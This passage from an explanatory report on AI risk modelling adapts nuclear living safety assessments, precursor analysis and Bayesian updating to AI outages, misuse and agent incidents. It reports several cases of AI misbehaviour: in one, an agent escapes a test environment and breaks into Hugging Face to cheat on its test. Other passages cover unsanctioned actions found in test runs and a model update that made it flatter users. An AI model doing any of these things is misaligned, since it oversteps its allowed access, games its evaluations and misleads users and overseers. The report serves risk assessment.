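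The same report gives one of the few public measurements of autonomy. In late 2025, only 16% of deployments at established companies and 27% at startups were true agents, which plan, act, observe the result and adapt. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single request to a model. Those percentages are almost a year old and have probably risen since. Because deployments differ so much in autonomy, a count of "AI deployments" is a poor measure of what AI systems could do to the firms that run them.

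Providers hold the best data on models, versions and usage volumes, but persuading these competing companies to share it is a separate problem. Even complete logs from every provider would leave gaps, because a provider can see that a model recommended a refund but often can't see whether an employee reviewed the recommendation or how much the refund cost.

### Usage as a measure of exposure

Insurers typically estimate exposure from a customer's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider both measures crude, since a large firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents is far less exposed than a smaller one that runs many AI customer-service agents. They would prefer to count either requests to the model or tokens, which are the fragments of text it reads and writes. Car insurers do something similar when they price a policy from recorded driving.

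An AI provider's revenue can also be a misleading measure of exposure, because many customers pay a flat fee. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, cites a subscriber to Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, whose work was billed to a pay-per-use account by mistake. Two days of use came to about $1,800 at list prices, at least nine times the monthly fee for the subscriber's plan, which was either $100 or $200. Gomes studies what heavy users cost the provider, not what harm they might do. But a modeller who estimated exposure from subscription income would count this subscriber the same as someone on the same plan who opened the program once a week.

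Different measures of usage can grow at very different rates. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the volume of ChatGPT messages grew eightfold in a year, while the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through OpenAI's API grew 320-fold. The two figures cover different products, but a modeller who scaled exposure by token use would estimate a growth factor forty times as large as one who scaled it by messages. Token use can rise without any increase in exposure, because a model may reason for longer before giving the same answer.

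Counting consequential actions would come closer to what the modeller wants. Gomes breaks the cost of a request into the tokens read, the tokens written and the calls to each tool. A modeller could keep the tool calls and replace the provider's cost with the value that each call puts at risk:

Value at stake = calls to each tool × value at risk per call, summed over all tools

A retailer whose agent issues 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $50 each, has $1 million a month at stake even if the agent uses very few tokens. A law firm that uses a model without tools to summarise a billion tokens of documents scores zero under the formula, which is too low because a lawyer may act on a bad summary. So the formula suits systems that act, but systems that advise need a separate estimate of how often people follow the advice and what a mistake costs them.

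Insurers have begun to price on volume. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re does so for aiSure, a product that backs companies' guarantees of how well their AI will perform. Each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports from customers could alert the insurer to a cluster of failures. The paper is based on Munich Re's public descriptions, not on the contracts.

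### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues state that over 80% of deployments depend on three foundation model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build applications on. If the figure is right, a failure at one provider could affect a large part of the economy, so it matters what the figure measures.

The Menlo Ventures report draws on a November 2025 survey by the firm and a research partner of 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents reported the share of their AI workloads that used each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by each company's scale and checked the results against public financial information. They estimated shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, a total of 88%.

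So the figure approximates money spent by American companies that already use AI, not the number of deployments. The difference could be large. If an average deployment with the remaining providers cost a tenth as much, the three leaders' 88% of spending would pay for only about 42% of deployments. Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Elsewhere in their paper, Trout and colleagues describe the figure more accurately, as a share of the market for companies' access to foundation models. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers.

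Other estimates agree that a few companies dominate but disagree about which:

| Source and period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |

The first row comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), and the last from Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications. Both can be right about the part of the market they see. But an insurer using Menlo Ventures' numbers would prepare mainly for a failure at Anthropic, while one using Langfuse's would prepare for a failure at OpenAI. The combined share of the top three providers is little help here, since most outages affect one provider at a time. An insurer needs to know how much of its own customers' business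 depends on each provider.

The shares also change quickly. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. By 2025, an exposure map made in 2023 would have shown the largest concentration at the wrong company.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why concentration may do less damage than one would expect from the raw shares. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a "hot backup" with another provider, ready to take over at once. Trout and colleagues do not say how many developers have tested those backups, though losses from an outage depend heavily on that number.

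### A 24-hour outage

Suppose 4,000 firms use the same AI provider, and the work that each does with it is worth $50,000 an hour. The firms have a fallback for three-quarters of this work, such as another model or employees who can take over. The remaining 25% stops when the provider does. The provider then goes down for 24 hours:

4,000 firms × $50,000 an hour × 25% × 24 hours = $1.2 billion

A year later the firms have dismissed some of the employees who could have taken over, and 50% of the work has no fallback. The same outage now costs $2.4 billion. The AI model, the provider's customer list and the number of requests it receives have not changed, so only the fallback field in the exposure records would show that the risk had doubled.

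Fallbacks that work for one firm may fail when 4,000 firms need them at once. If the other providers have room for only 80% of the diverted work, a fifth of the diverted 75% also stops. That is another 15% of the total, which raises the original loss from $1.2 billion to $1.92 billion. Trout and colleagues warn that developers designed today's model-switching arrangements to manage load at individual organisations, and that AI providers, unlike the big cloud companies, do not yet have a proven record of staying online.

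The financial module can produce a much smaller loss for the same event. Each firm in the original case loses $300,000. If every firm had cover that began after 12 hours, insurers would pay half the total, or $600 million. A 12-hour outage would cost the firms $600 million and the insurers nothing. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control their exposure by setting low limits and excluding large failures at AI providers, so real insured losses could be close to zero. A regulator who used insurance claims to judge the danger of an outage would badly underestimate it.

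The example also applies the same loss to every firm and every hour, although a late invoice does far less harm than a cancelled operation, and the harm can grow with time, as with a water outage. With real records, a modeller would replace the $50,000 with a separate loss curve for each sector.

### Where the comparison with hurricanes breaks down

A provider's customer list shows who is exposed to an outage, but for misuse the exposed parties are the possible victims. Laux and colleagues describe an attacker who used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries in early 2026. The attacker looked for devices with an exposed management connection and a weak password, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices themselves. A modeller would need to count badly configured devices to measure exposure to that attack, and no AI provider's customer records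 contain that information.

A system can also cause harm before anyone has bought it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment through previously unknown software flaws, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find information that would help it cheat on the test. Laux and colleagues class this as an automated decision failure. Counting the tested system's customers would not have measured Hugging Face's exposure.

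Unlike hurricanes, attackers look for easier targets when some potential victims protect themselves. Suppose a criminal group has time to attack 50 firms a month and can choose from 10,000 with the same weakness. If half of those firms fix it, the group would still attack 50 of the other 5,000, but a model built like a hurricane model would predict half as many victims. The number of victims depends on the group's capacity, which AI could raise from 50 to 500 firms a month by automating the work, even if the number of weak firms stayed the same. Anyone modelling misuse therefore has to estimate attackers' capacity as well as exposure.

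AI failures also differ from storms in their timing. A storm weakens as it moves inland, and an insurer can limit its losses by covering houses in several regions. But an AI provider can change a model for all its users at once, so spreading customers across countries gives little protection. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. To spread this risk, an insurer has to cover different providers and model versions. Fast updates also let providers repair a flaw everywhere at once, so losses from a hidden weakness have less time to build up. Trout and colleagues think people underrate this advantage.

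### Whether provider concentration fits the model

Leung and colleagues call foundation model concentration the one genuinely new insurability problem among the 55 AI threats they examined. They argue that it is not a standard correlated-loss problem, and they found no public insurance product that covers its effects across many insured firms.

They object that concentration lacks two features of ordinary catastrophes. The trigger for a hurricane or a pandemic comes from outside the insured system, and its severity rises with something measurable, such as wind speed or the number of infections. When a provider's new model version begins to give false answers to one type of question, every firm that uses it is affected together, with no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Without such a scale, a modeller cannot draw a vulnerability curve. Investors cannot easily buy catastrophe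 bonds either, because these often pay out when a measurement crosses a set threshold, and a provider's outage report or decision to restore an old version may bear little relation to insurers' losses.

This argument is much stronger for faulty output than for outages. An outage has an obvious measure of severity, the number of hours offline, and its trigger lies outside the customers' control. The calculation for the 4,000 firms required only these two features. Power failures share them, and Leung and colleagues include power failures among the standard cases.

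A rough scale for faulty output might combine the error rate with the time before anyone notices. Suppose each of the 4,000 firms processes 1,000 transactions an hour through the model, and a bad update makes 1% of them wrong, at $20 each. The errors cost the firms $800,000 an hour in total. If someone catches the fault after a day, the total is $19.2 million; after 30 days, it is $576 million, nearly half the cost of the 24-hour outage. Firms notice an outage within minutes, but nobody has good data on how long they take to notice a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

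## Updating the model as deployments change

In the example of the 24-hour outage, the loss doubled within a year because firms had dismissed employees who could have taken over the work. A risk model built at the start of that year would have underestimated the loss by half by the end, unless someone had updated the fallback figure. Risk models of nuclear plants also become outdated as operators replace pumps, rewrite procedures and learn which parts fail more often than expected. Nuclear engineers have had decades to work out how to keep their models current.

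### Living assessments of nuclear plants

Engineers use a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) to identify the combinations of equipment failure, human error and outside hazards that could cause an accident at a nuclear plant, and to estimate how often each would occur. The basic version covers accidents only up to damage to the reactor core. Fuller versions also cover releases of radioactive material, and then harm to people and land. The 2024 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example target for core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones.

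Many of the world's nuclear plants maintain a "living PSA", according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). The IAEA's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) requires analysts to update the model as necessary to match the plant's current design and operation, and to document it so that a reader can trace each part to information about the plant or to an analyst's assumption. An engineer who replaces a pump, for example, has to be able to find every number that depended on the old one. Early PSAs often made such tracing difficult, which was one reason the IAEA thought some of them unsuitable for planning maintenance or design changes.

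Plant staff report each change to the PSA team, which makes a quick assessment and enters it in a logbook. If the change has no effect on the model, the team does nothing more. If the effect is small, the team holds the change until the next update, and if it is large, the team schedules an update at once. Small changes go in the logbook because several together may justify an update that none would justify alone. The IAEA suggests assessing every change within a year. It also suggests auditing the process and formally amending the model every three years, even if no change has required an update.

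The same document calls continuous updating impracticable, because the team would lose control of the changes and the paperwork and would not have enough people. An AI risk model can probably be updated continuously only in part. Some inputs can change every hour, but the maintainers have to change the model's logic in controlled steps. The work also takes a lot of labour. The IAEA estimated that a basic PSA takes 96 to 200 person-months, and maintaining it takes either at least one dedicated engineer at the plant supported by an outside team, or an in-house team of perhaps four to seven experts. Those figures are from the 1990s and apply to a plant whose design changes slowly. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months would probably need more people per system.

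### Risk monitors

A PSA normally gives an average risk over the year. Operators deciding whether to take a pump out of service this week need to know the current risk, so many plants also run a *risk monitor*, software that recalculates the risk for the plant's current state. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor that reads the plant's status from its information systems in real time and uses the living PSA to recalculate the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material.

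Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 0.00002 a year, and taking a backup pump out of service raises it to 0.00008. If the pump is out for three days, the added probability of core damage is:

(0.00008 − 0.00002) × 3 / 365 ≈ 0.0000005

That is about one in two million. If a diesel generator fails during the same three days, having both out of service may add far more risk than the sum of their separate effects, because each was the other's backup. The operators may then want to postpone the maintenance.

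Plants assign actions to different levels of risk. A tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, describes four colour-coded levels (EPRI 2026). Green means normal working. Yellow may begin at twice the base risk, so the plant in the example would be at least yellow while its pump was out. Orange calls for more risk management actions. Operators never enter red voluntarily, and if the plant does enter it, they must control the risk carefully until they can reduce it or shut the plant down.

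The IAEA distinguishes reconfiguring a monitor, which operators may do daily, from updating it, which happens as often as the living PSA is updated. An AI provider could build a similar monitor that shows the current risk given the number of users, the active safeguards and the permissions that agents hold. Operators could then see how much risk an hour without a misuse filter would add.

Such a monitor would have the same gaps as the model it is based on. The IAEA warns that a monitor whose model leaves out fires or earthquakes may not show the importance of equipment installed to deal with them. Likewise, an AI monitor that covered only outages would show no increase in risk when someone switched off the misuse filter.

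Simplifications that are harmless in an annual average can also cause errors when the model is updated for a particular configuration. For a reactor with three steam generators, analysts commonly assume that any burst tube occurs in one particular generator, at three times its true frequency. This gives the right total but distorts the ranking of equipment, and the risk estimate is wrong when the equipment out of service belongs to one of the other two generators. Similarly, an AI modeller who assigned every outage to the largest of three providers might get an accurate yearly total but a useless figure for a firm that switched providers.

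### Near misses as evidence

Core damage is so rare that nobody can check a probabilistic safety assessment by counting accidents. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse potentially serious events short of an accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The first major report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), reviewed plants' event reports from 1969 to 1979.

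A *precursor* is an event that completed part of a risk pathway without causing the full harm. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two ways to measure how likely a precursor was to lead to core damage in a nuclear reactor. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event and the failures that came with it. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage increased over the time it was broken.

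The increase is calculated the same way as for the risk monitor. If the backup pump had been broken for 30 days, the added probability would be 0.00006 × 30 / 365, or about five in a million. A broken-equipment event counts as a precursor if the added probability is at least one in a million. The NRC's page on the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls an event "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. Significant precursors are used in reports to Congress.

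A contractor screens the plants' reports against a checklist, which removes about 85% of them. For events that remain after the screening and a further review, an analyst changes the plant's risk model to match what happened. The IAEA's rule is to treat every failure that occurred as certain but leave everything that worked at its usual probability of failure. If an operator noticed a leak in time, the model still includes the chance that the operator would have missed it. Otherwise every near miss would have a conditional probability of core damage of zero, because none of them led to core damage.

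Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. In an example from the NRC, an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been unable to work since the previous test. Another generator was out for five days of planned maintenance during that month. Anyone who examined the two outages separately would miss the five days when neither generator was available.

Davis-Besse, an American plant, has one of the highest scores. In 2002, inspectors there found cracked nozzles, damage to the reactor vessel head, and possible faults in the emergency cooling. The NRC estimated that these problems raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. No core damage occurred, so a count of accidents would not have included the event.

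### A maintenance procedure for AI

AI modellers have less guidance. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, review and record-keeping out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable. Jackson and colleagues discuss updating, and think tracking a model's assumptions is more tractable than proving its accuracy. They propose a record that links the assumptions behind each parameter to evidence and a level of confidence.

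The maintainers would begin with that register. For the file-store assistant, whose users run its commands themselves, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Update trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user in ten asks for a tidy-up each year | Provider's logs | High | The share changes by a quarter |
| One request in 1,000 produces a destructive command | 20,000 test runs | Medium | A new model version |
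| Users notice 19 mistakes in 20 | A trial with 200 users | Low | The assistant can run its own commands |
| Half the stores have no usable backup | A survey two years old | Low | A new survey, or losses that do not fit |

The entries are invented, like the example. The last column lists *update triggers*, which are changes named in advance that require the maintainers to revise the model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report suggested four kinds: a significantly more capable AI model, a newly documented attack campaign, new results from a capability evaluation, and the failure of a core assumption. These triggers need more precise definitions to be binding, because a developer that never defines "significantly more capable" can always decide that its latest model doesn't qualify.

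Participants did not agree on how often maintainers should update the model, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that fixed dates alone were a poor guide. A model revised every January would miss a dangerous release in February, and in a quiet year the January revision might waste scarce staff time. This argument is convincing, but evidence can prompt an update only if somebody notices it. The nuclear approach addresses both problems by requiring immediate updates for large changes and an audit every few years regardless. AI risk models would need audits much more often than every three years.

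After naming the triggers, the maintainers collect signals. Jackson and colleagues list threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use models through developers' APIs. Different organisations hold these, so someone needs access to them and the authority to act. Companies may also need protected channels before they will report incidents.

When an event triggers an update, the maintainers decide which parts of the model it affects, change them, recalculate and have someone else check the work. The IAEA recommends the same quality controls for a revision as for the original model, although the maintainers can limit them to the affected parts. They then record a version number, the reason for the change and the date up to which the model reflects the real system, and keep the previous version so that anyone can work out why last year's figure was different.

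Finally, they notify the people who use the results. An insurer that set its premiums using version 3 needs to know that version 4 doubles the estimate of expected loss, and a regulator may need to reopen an approval.

### New exposure, new parameters, new structure

The notice should also explain what kind of update it was. In the original example, ten million users ran the assistant's commands themselves and the average annual loss was $250,000. Three different changes would each raise it:

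| Change | What the maintainers update | New average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Users increase to 12 million | Exposure data | $300,000 |
| A new version produces a destructive command once in 500 requests | A parameter value | $500,000 |
| The assistant starts to run its own commands | The structure of the model | $5 million |

A provider's logs can update the model's exposure data automatically, as a plant's status updates a risk monitor. Changing a parameter value takes more care, because someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Changing the model's structure takes the most work. For example, when the assistant runs its own commands, the pathway no longer includes the step in which users notice the mistake. The $5 million figure covers only the old pathway with that step removed. An assistant that can run commands might also wipe a data store that nobody asked it to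 tidy, and the old model doesn't include that event.

If maintainers account for a structural change by adjusting a parameter, their model can match total losses and still lead them to recommend the wrong safeguard. Suppose losses rise twentyfold because the assistant now runs its own commands, but the maintainers don't know about this change. They could match the new total by raising the model's rate of destructive commands from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. They would then recommend retraining the assistant, when it would be easier to make it ask for confirmation before running commands.

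### A worked update

New data on rare events usually arrives as a small count, often zero or one. Bayesian updating combines that count with what the modeller believed before. The standard choice for the rate of a random event is a *gamma distribution*, which has two parameters here. The shape, a, acts like a number of past events, and b is the amount of past exposure. The mean rate is a/b and its standard deviation is √a/b. After k events in t further units of exposure, the modeller adds k to the shape and t to the exposure:

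Updated mean = (a + k) / (b + t)

Suppose the event is an AI agent damaging an outside company's systems, and one unit of exposure is 100 million agent tasks. The modeller starts with a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5 and 10 units of exposure, which gives a mean of 0.05 events per unit. Updating the Jeffreys prior, a common neutral starting point, on 10 units with no events gives the same distribution.

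If one event occurs in the next unit, the mean almost triples, to 1.5 / 11, or 0.136. If none occurs, it falls by only 9%, to 0.5 / 11, or 0.045, because the modeller already expected no events.

If usage grows and the following year has three units of exposure, the model predicts 0.136 × 3, or 0.41 events, after one event has occurred, with a 30% chance of at least one more. If none has occurred, it predicts 0.14 events and an 11% chance of at least one. The 0.41 is about eight times the 0.05 that the modeller originally expected from a single unit. New evidence about the rate accounts for a factor of 2.7 and growth in usage for a factor of three, so the maintainers should report the two separately.

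Nuclear analysts use similar methods for equipment. *Advancement in Living Probabilistic Safety Assessment (LPSA)* describes a method that combines a binomial model with a beta distribution to update the probability that a component fails when needed. A pump of a given design changes little from year to year, but a developer may replace an AI model in that time, and data on the old model is only partly relevant to the new one.

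A simple remedy is to give the old data less weight. At 30%, the original shape of 0.5 becomes 0.15 and the 10 units of exposure become 3. The mean is still 0.05, but the standard deviation rises from 0.071 to 0.129, so the estimate responds more strongly to whatever happens next:

| | Old data at full weight | Old data at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and exposure | 0.5 and 10 | 0.15 and 3 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
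| Standard deviation | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Mean after one event in one more unit | 0.136 | 0.288 |
| Mean after no event in one more unit | 0.045 | 0.038 |

The mean stays the same because the modeller claims only to know less about the new model, not that it is more or less dangerous. If tests suggest that it is twice as dangerous, the modeller has to raise the mean as well. The mean also depends on the method of discounting. Discounting only the ten quiet units and leaving the shape at 0.5 would give a mean of 0.167, more than three times as high, from the same history.

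The 30% weight is a judgement about how similar the two AI models are, made before anyone has much experience with the new one. With a weight of 10%, one event in the next unit would raise the mean to 0.525, compared with 0.136 at full weight, so the choice of weight can change the estimate after a single incident almost fourfold. The maintainers should record the weight in the assumption register and publish results for several values of it. Even a very low weight will not make the estimate reliable if the new AI model can do something that its predecessor couldn't do at all.

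### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test accessed external systems without permission, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported catastrophic losses from these incidents, so a modeller who counts only catastrophes still has a count of zero. The modeller could learn more from the incidents by using precursor analysis.

An analyst would first lay out a pathway to severe harm. Suppose it has five steps. An agent leaves its test environment, enters an outside system, finds that the system controls something critical, damages it, and does so before defenders can react. The first two steps happened, so the analyst treats them as certain. The others keep their usual probabilities, which for illustration could be 5%, 10% and 20%:

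0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

Each incident would then have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If agents reach this point four times a year, the expected frequency is 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years. This estimate is more informative than zero, and a fifth incident would change it.

The IAEA's rule also applies to luck, so even if defenders caught the intruding agent, the analyst still uses a 20% chance that they would have failed. It's harder to decide how to treat the agent's objective. One could argue that the 10% is too high because the agent at Hugging Face was trying to cheat on a test and had little reason to destroy anything. One could also argue that the objective came from that particular test, and that another agent with the same skills could be pursuing something worse. The choice between these views could change the result by a factor of ten, and the incident alone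 doesn't provide enough evidence to make it.

The three probabilities are also much less certain than those for a nuclear plant, where analysts have component records and an existing model of each reactor. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. It would therefore make little sense to call an AI incident "significant" because its estimate meets the NRC's threshold of 1 in 1,000.

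Treating the steps as independent would probably underestimate the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. An agent that has broken into a well-run company has shown that it is more capable than average. If the analyst therefore raises the last two probabilities to 30% and 40%, the conditional probability becomes 0.006, six times the first estimate.

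The count of incidents is also uncertain. US nuclear plants are legally required to report certain events, and the NRC checks those reports against common criteria. But Jackson and colleagues find that AI near misses are not well documented, so when four incidents are known, the true number could be four or forty. Repairs also complicate the forecast, because a developer that fixes the flaw in its test environment makes a repeat less likely without learning how many other flaws remain.

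### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Tests offer much more data than incidents do. AISI reported in August 2026 that 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards off, or 8.2%, included unsanctioned actions. Because there were so few runs, the uncertainty range is roughly 4% to 14%. The 8.2% rate may not apply to the tasks that agents carry out for customers. If it did, 82,000 of every million tasks would include unsanctioned actions.

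That calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble the tests and that the deployed agents have no safeguards. A better one includes both as steps:

Unsanctioned actions = tasks × share resembling the test × test rate × share that safeguards miss

If one task in 1,000 resembles the test and safeguards miss 5% of the unsanctioned actions, a million tasks produce about four missed actions. If one task in 100 resembles the test and safeguards miss half, they produce about 410. The test result is the same in both cases. More runs would narrow the 4% to 14% range, but not the hundredfold difference from the two unmeasured steps. A provider could reduce that difference by sampling real tasks from its logs and repeating the tests with the safeguards on.

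The test rate can also understate the rate in deployment, because customers may give agents access to systems that the testers never tried, and a task that runs for a week offers more opportunities for unsanctioned actions than a short test. These actions also differ enormously in the harm they do, so a modeller still needs to estimate the severity of each. The test rate is most useful for comparisons. If a new AI model takes unsanctioned actions in 20 of 122 runs on the same tests, that is good evidence that something has become worse and a good reason to update the risk model.

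### Why incident trends mislead

Reports of harm from real deployments avoid the problem of artificial tests, but their number depends on how much people use AI and how often they report what goes wrong:

Reported incidents = usage × incidents per unit of usage × share reported

Suppose that usage quadruples in a year while the systems become twice as safe and people become twice as likely to report an incident:

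| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage, in units | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents per unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 80 |
| Reported incidents per unit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose usage and reported incidents both quadruple while actual incidents only double. The report count then overstates the increase in incidents. Each use has become safer, because incidents grew more slowly than usage. Dividing reports by usage corrects for the growth in usage, but the result stays flat because the rise in the share of incidents reported offsets the fall in incidents per use.

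Trout and colleagues plot this kind of ratio for frontier AI, dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage, and find that it has been falling. They test the result by leaving out one or two of the series that make up the indices, and they discuss biases in both indices and whether the ratio measures what they want to know. Their caution is warranted, because the ratio could fall because AI systems are becoming safer or because reporting has failed to keep up with usage. Trout and colleagues estimate that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, and it would be surprising if the collection of incident reports had grown as quickly.

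The choice of usage measure can by itself make the incident rate fall. If incidents had risen eightfold, as OpenAI's message volume did, incidents per message would have stayed flat, but incidents per reasoning token would have fallen by almost 98%, because reasoning tokens rose 320-fold.

Modellers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents goes unreported by comparing two sources. Suppose insurers' claims contain 50 incidents, press reports contain 40, and 10 appear in both. A quarter of the press incidents are in the claims. If the same is true of all incidents, there were about 200 in total, and the two sources together have found 80 of them. The method assumes that appearing in one source does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. A dramatic incident is likely to appear in both, so the true number is probably higher.

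A change in the modellers' methods can also look like a trend. In 2018 the NRC began to include earthquakes in its analysis of all degraded equipment, and in 2020 it added high winds. A fault that scored just below one in a million in 2017 might have counted as a precursor in 2020. The IAEA warns that such trends can mislead unless analysts use the same models, methods and assumptions throughout. An AI team that revises its model several times a year would have to rescore old incidents with each new version before comparing them with recent ones.

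The trend in incidents per use, even if it is measured correctly, can differ from the trend in harm because the amount of use and the severity of incidents also change. In the table, incidents per use halved, but the number of incidents doubled. On severity, Trout and colleagues contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025, and conclude that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse. If one death replaced ten false refund promises, a ratio that counts every incident equally would fall.

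## Sharing data between competing developers

Competing developers own the evidence that modellers need for these updates. Each developer can count its own users, incidents and near misses, but those counts cover only part of the risk.

Serious incidents are rare, so a single developer may have too few to estimate a rate. If its agents complete a billion tasks without damaging an outside system, the true rate could still be as high as three per billion, at the 95% confidence level. Five developers with the same clean record could together rule out any rate above 0.6 per billion. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues similarly argue that organisations judge more accurately which software flaws to fix first when they have more data on attacks.

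Pooling can also hide one dangerous product among several safe ones. If ten developers each complete a billion tasks and one of them has all five incidents, the pooled rate is 0.5 per billion, a tenth of that developer's own rate. Statisticians handle this with a hierarchical model, which estimates how much developers differ and moves each one's rate towards the average, especially for developers with little data. But the model requires a separate count from each developer, and some may be willing to contribute only to a total.

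Users also move between models. If one developer bans an attacker, the attacker can open an account with another, and the first developer will record less misuse even though the attacker is still active. Or an attacker might ask one developer's model to write a convincing email and another's to write a program that steals passwords. Neither developer sees the whole attack, and a modeller who added up their records would count two minor attempts instead of one serious one.

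Developers also have dependencies in common that their own records don't show. Suppose one provider has 4,000 business customers, another has 3,000, and 2,500 firms use both. Those 2,500 firms appear to have a backup, but if both providers run on the same cloud service, the firms lose both when it fails. To identify these firms, someone has to compare the two customer lists and ask each provider where its models run.

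### What they could share

Some of this information would do little harm if it leaked, and some could help an attacker directly:

| Information | Use in a risk model | Main obstacles | Less sensitive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage totals | Exposure | Trade secrets, competition law | A total for all developers, after a delay |
| Incident records | Frequency and severity | Liability, user privacy | Counts by type and size of loss |
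| Evaluation results | Chance that a step of an attack succeeds | Trade secrets, especially before release | Scores on a common test |
| Safeguard failures | Share of attacks that get through | Misuse | Failure rates, without the prompts that worked |
| Detailed threat scenarios | Steps of the risk pathway | Misuse | One probability range for the whole pathway |

Incident records are awkward to share because they can become evidence in a lawsuit. A lawyer for someone harmed by an agent would want to know about every earlier case in which the agent misbehaved, and sharing a list of those cases with rivals would make them easier to find. The records may also contain users' conversations, which can identify people even with their names removed.

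A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model. Sharing the prompt can therefore help competitors repair their own systems, but it is also dangerous because a criminal who obtained it could attack several companies' models.

Competition law is a particular problem for sharing usage totals, because rivals that know each other's sales can more easily coordinate their prices. American antitrust agencies offered a safe zone for exchanging such data until 2023, when they withdrew the guidance that defined it. They wrote the guidance for health care, but lawyers in other industries relied on it too. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than 25% of it. AI developers would have struggled to meet these conditions,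 since Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than 25% of the American business market, and a risk model that changes monthly can't wait three months for data. An exchange outside the safe zone was never automatically illegal, but its members had to defend it on its merits. By contrast, the agencies said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

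### Arrangements in other industries

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

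Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards. Analysts remove their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, does not use the reports for enforcement, except where they describe crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reported within ten days. NASA was a good choice to hold the reports because it knows aviation and can't take away anyone's licence.

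Four other arrangements solve the problem differently:

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | What protects contributors | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | NASA | No names, and limits on penalties | Over two million reports and regular safety alerts |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO (1979) | A body that the operators fund | Confidential plant ratings | Inspections by peers and shared warnings about faults |
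| Closed Claims Project (mid-1980s) | American anaesthetists' professional society | No names, and only finished cases | Evidence for better monitoring of patients |
| Sector information-sharing centres (from 1999) | A members' body for each industry | Rules on passing information on, and some legal protection | Fast warnings of attacks, but little data on losses |
| CyberAcuView (2021) | A company that cyber insurers own | Restricted access to pooled data | Shared data standards, but few public results |

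In the Closed Claims Project, anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and recorded each case on a standard form. They found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were not breathing properly. This strengthened the case for monitors that track oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped cause a sharp fall in deaths while insurance became more widely available. Anaesthetists' drugs and training were also improving at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the project.

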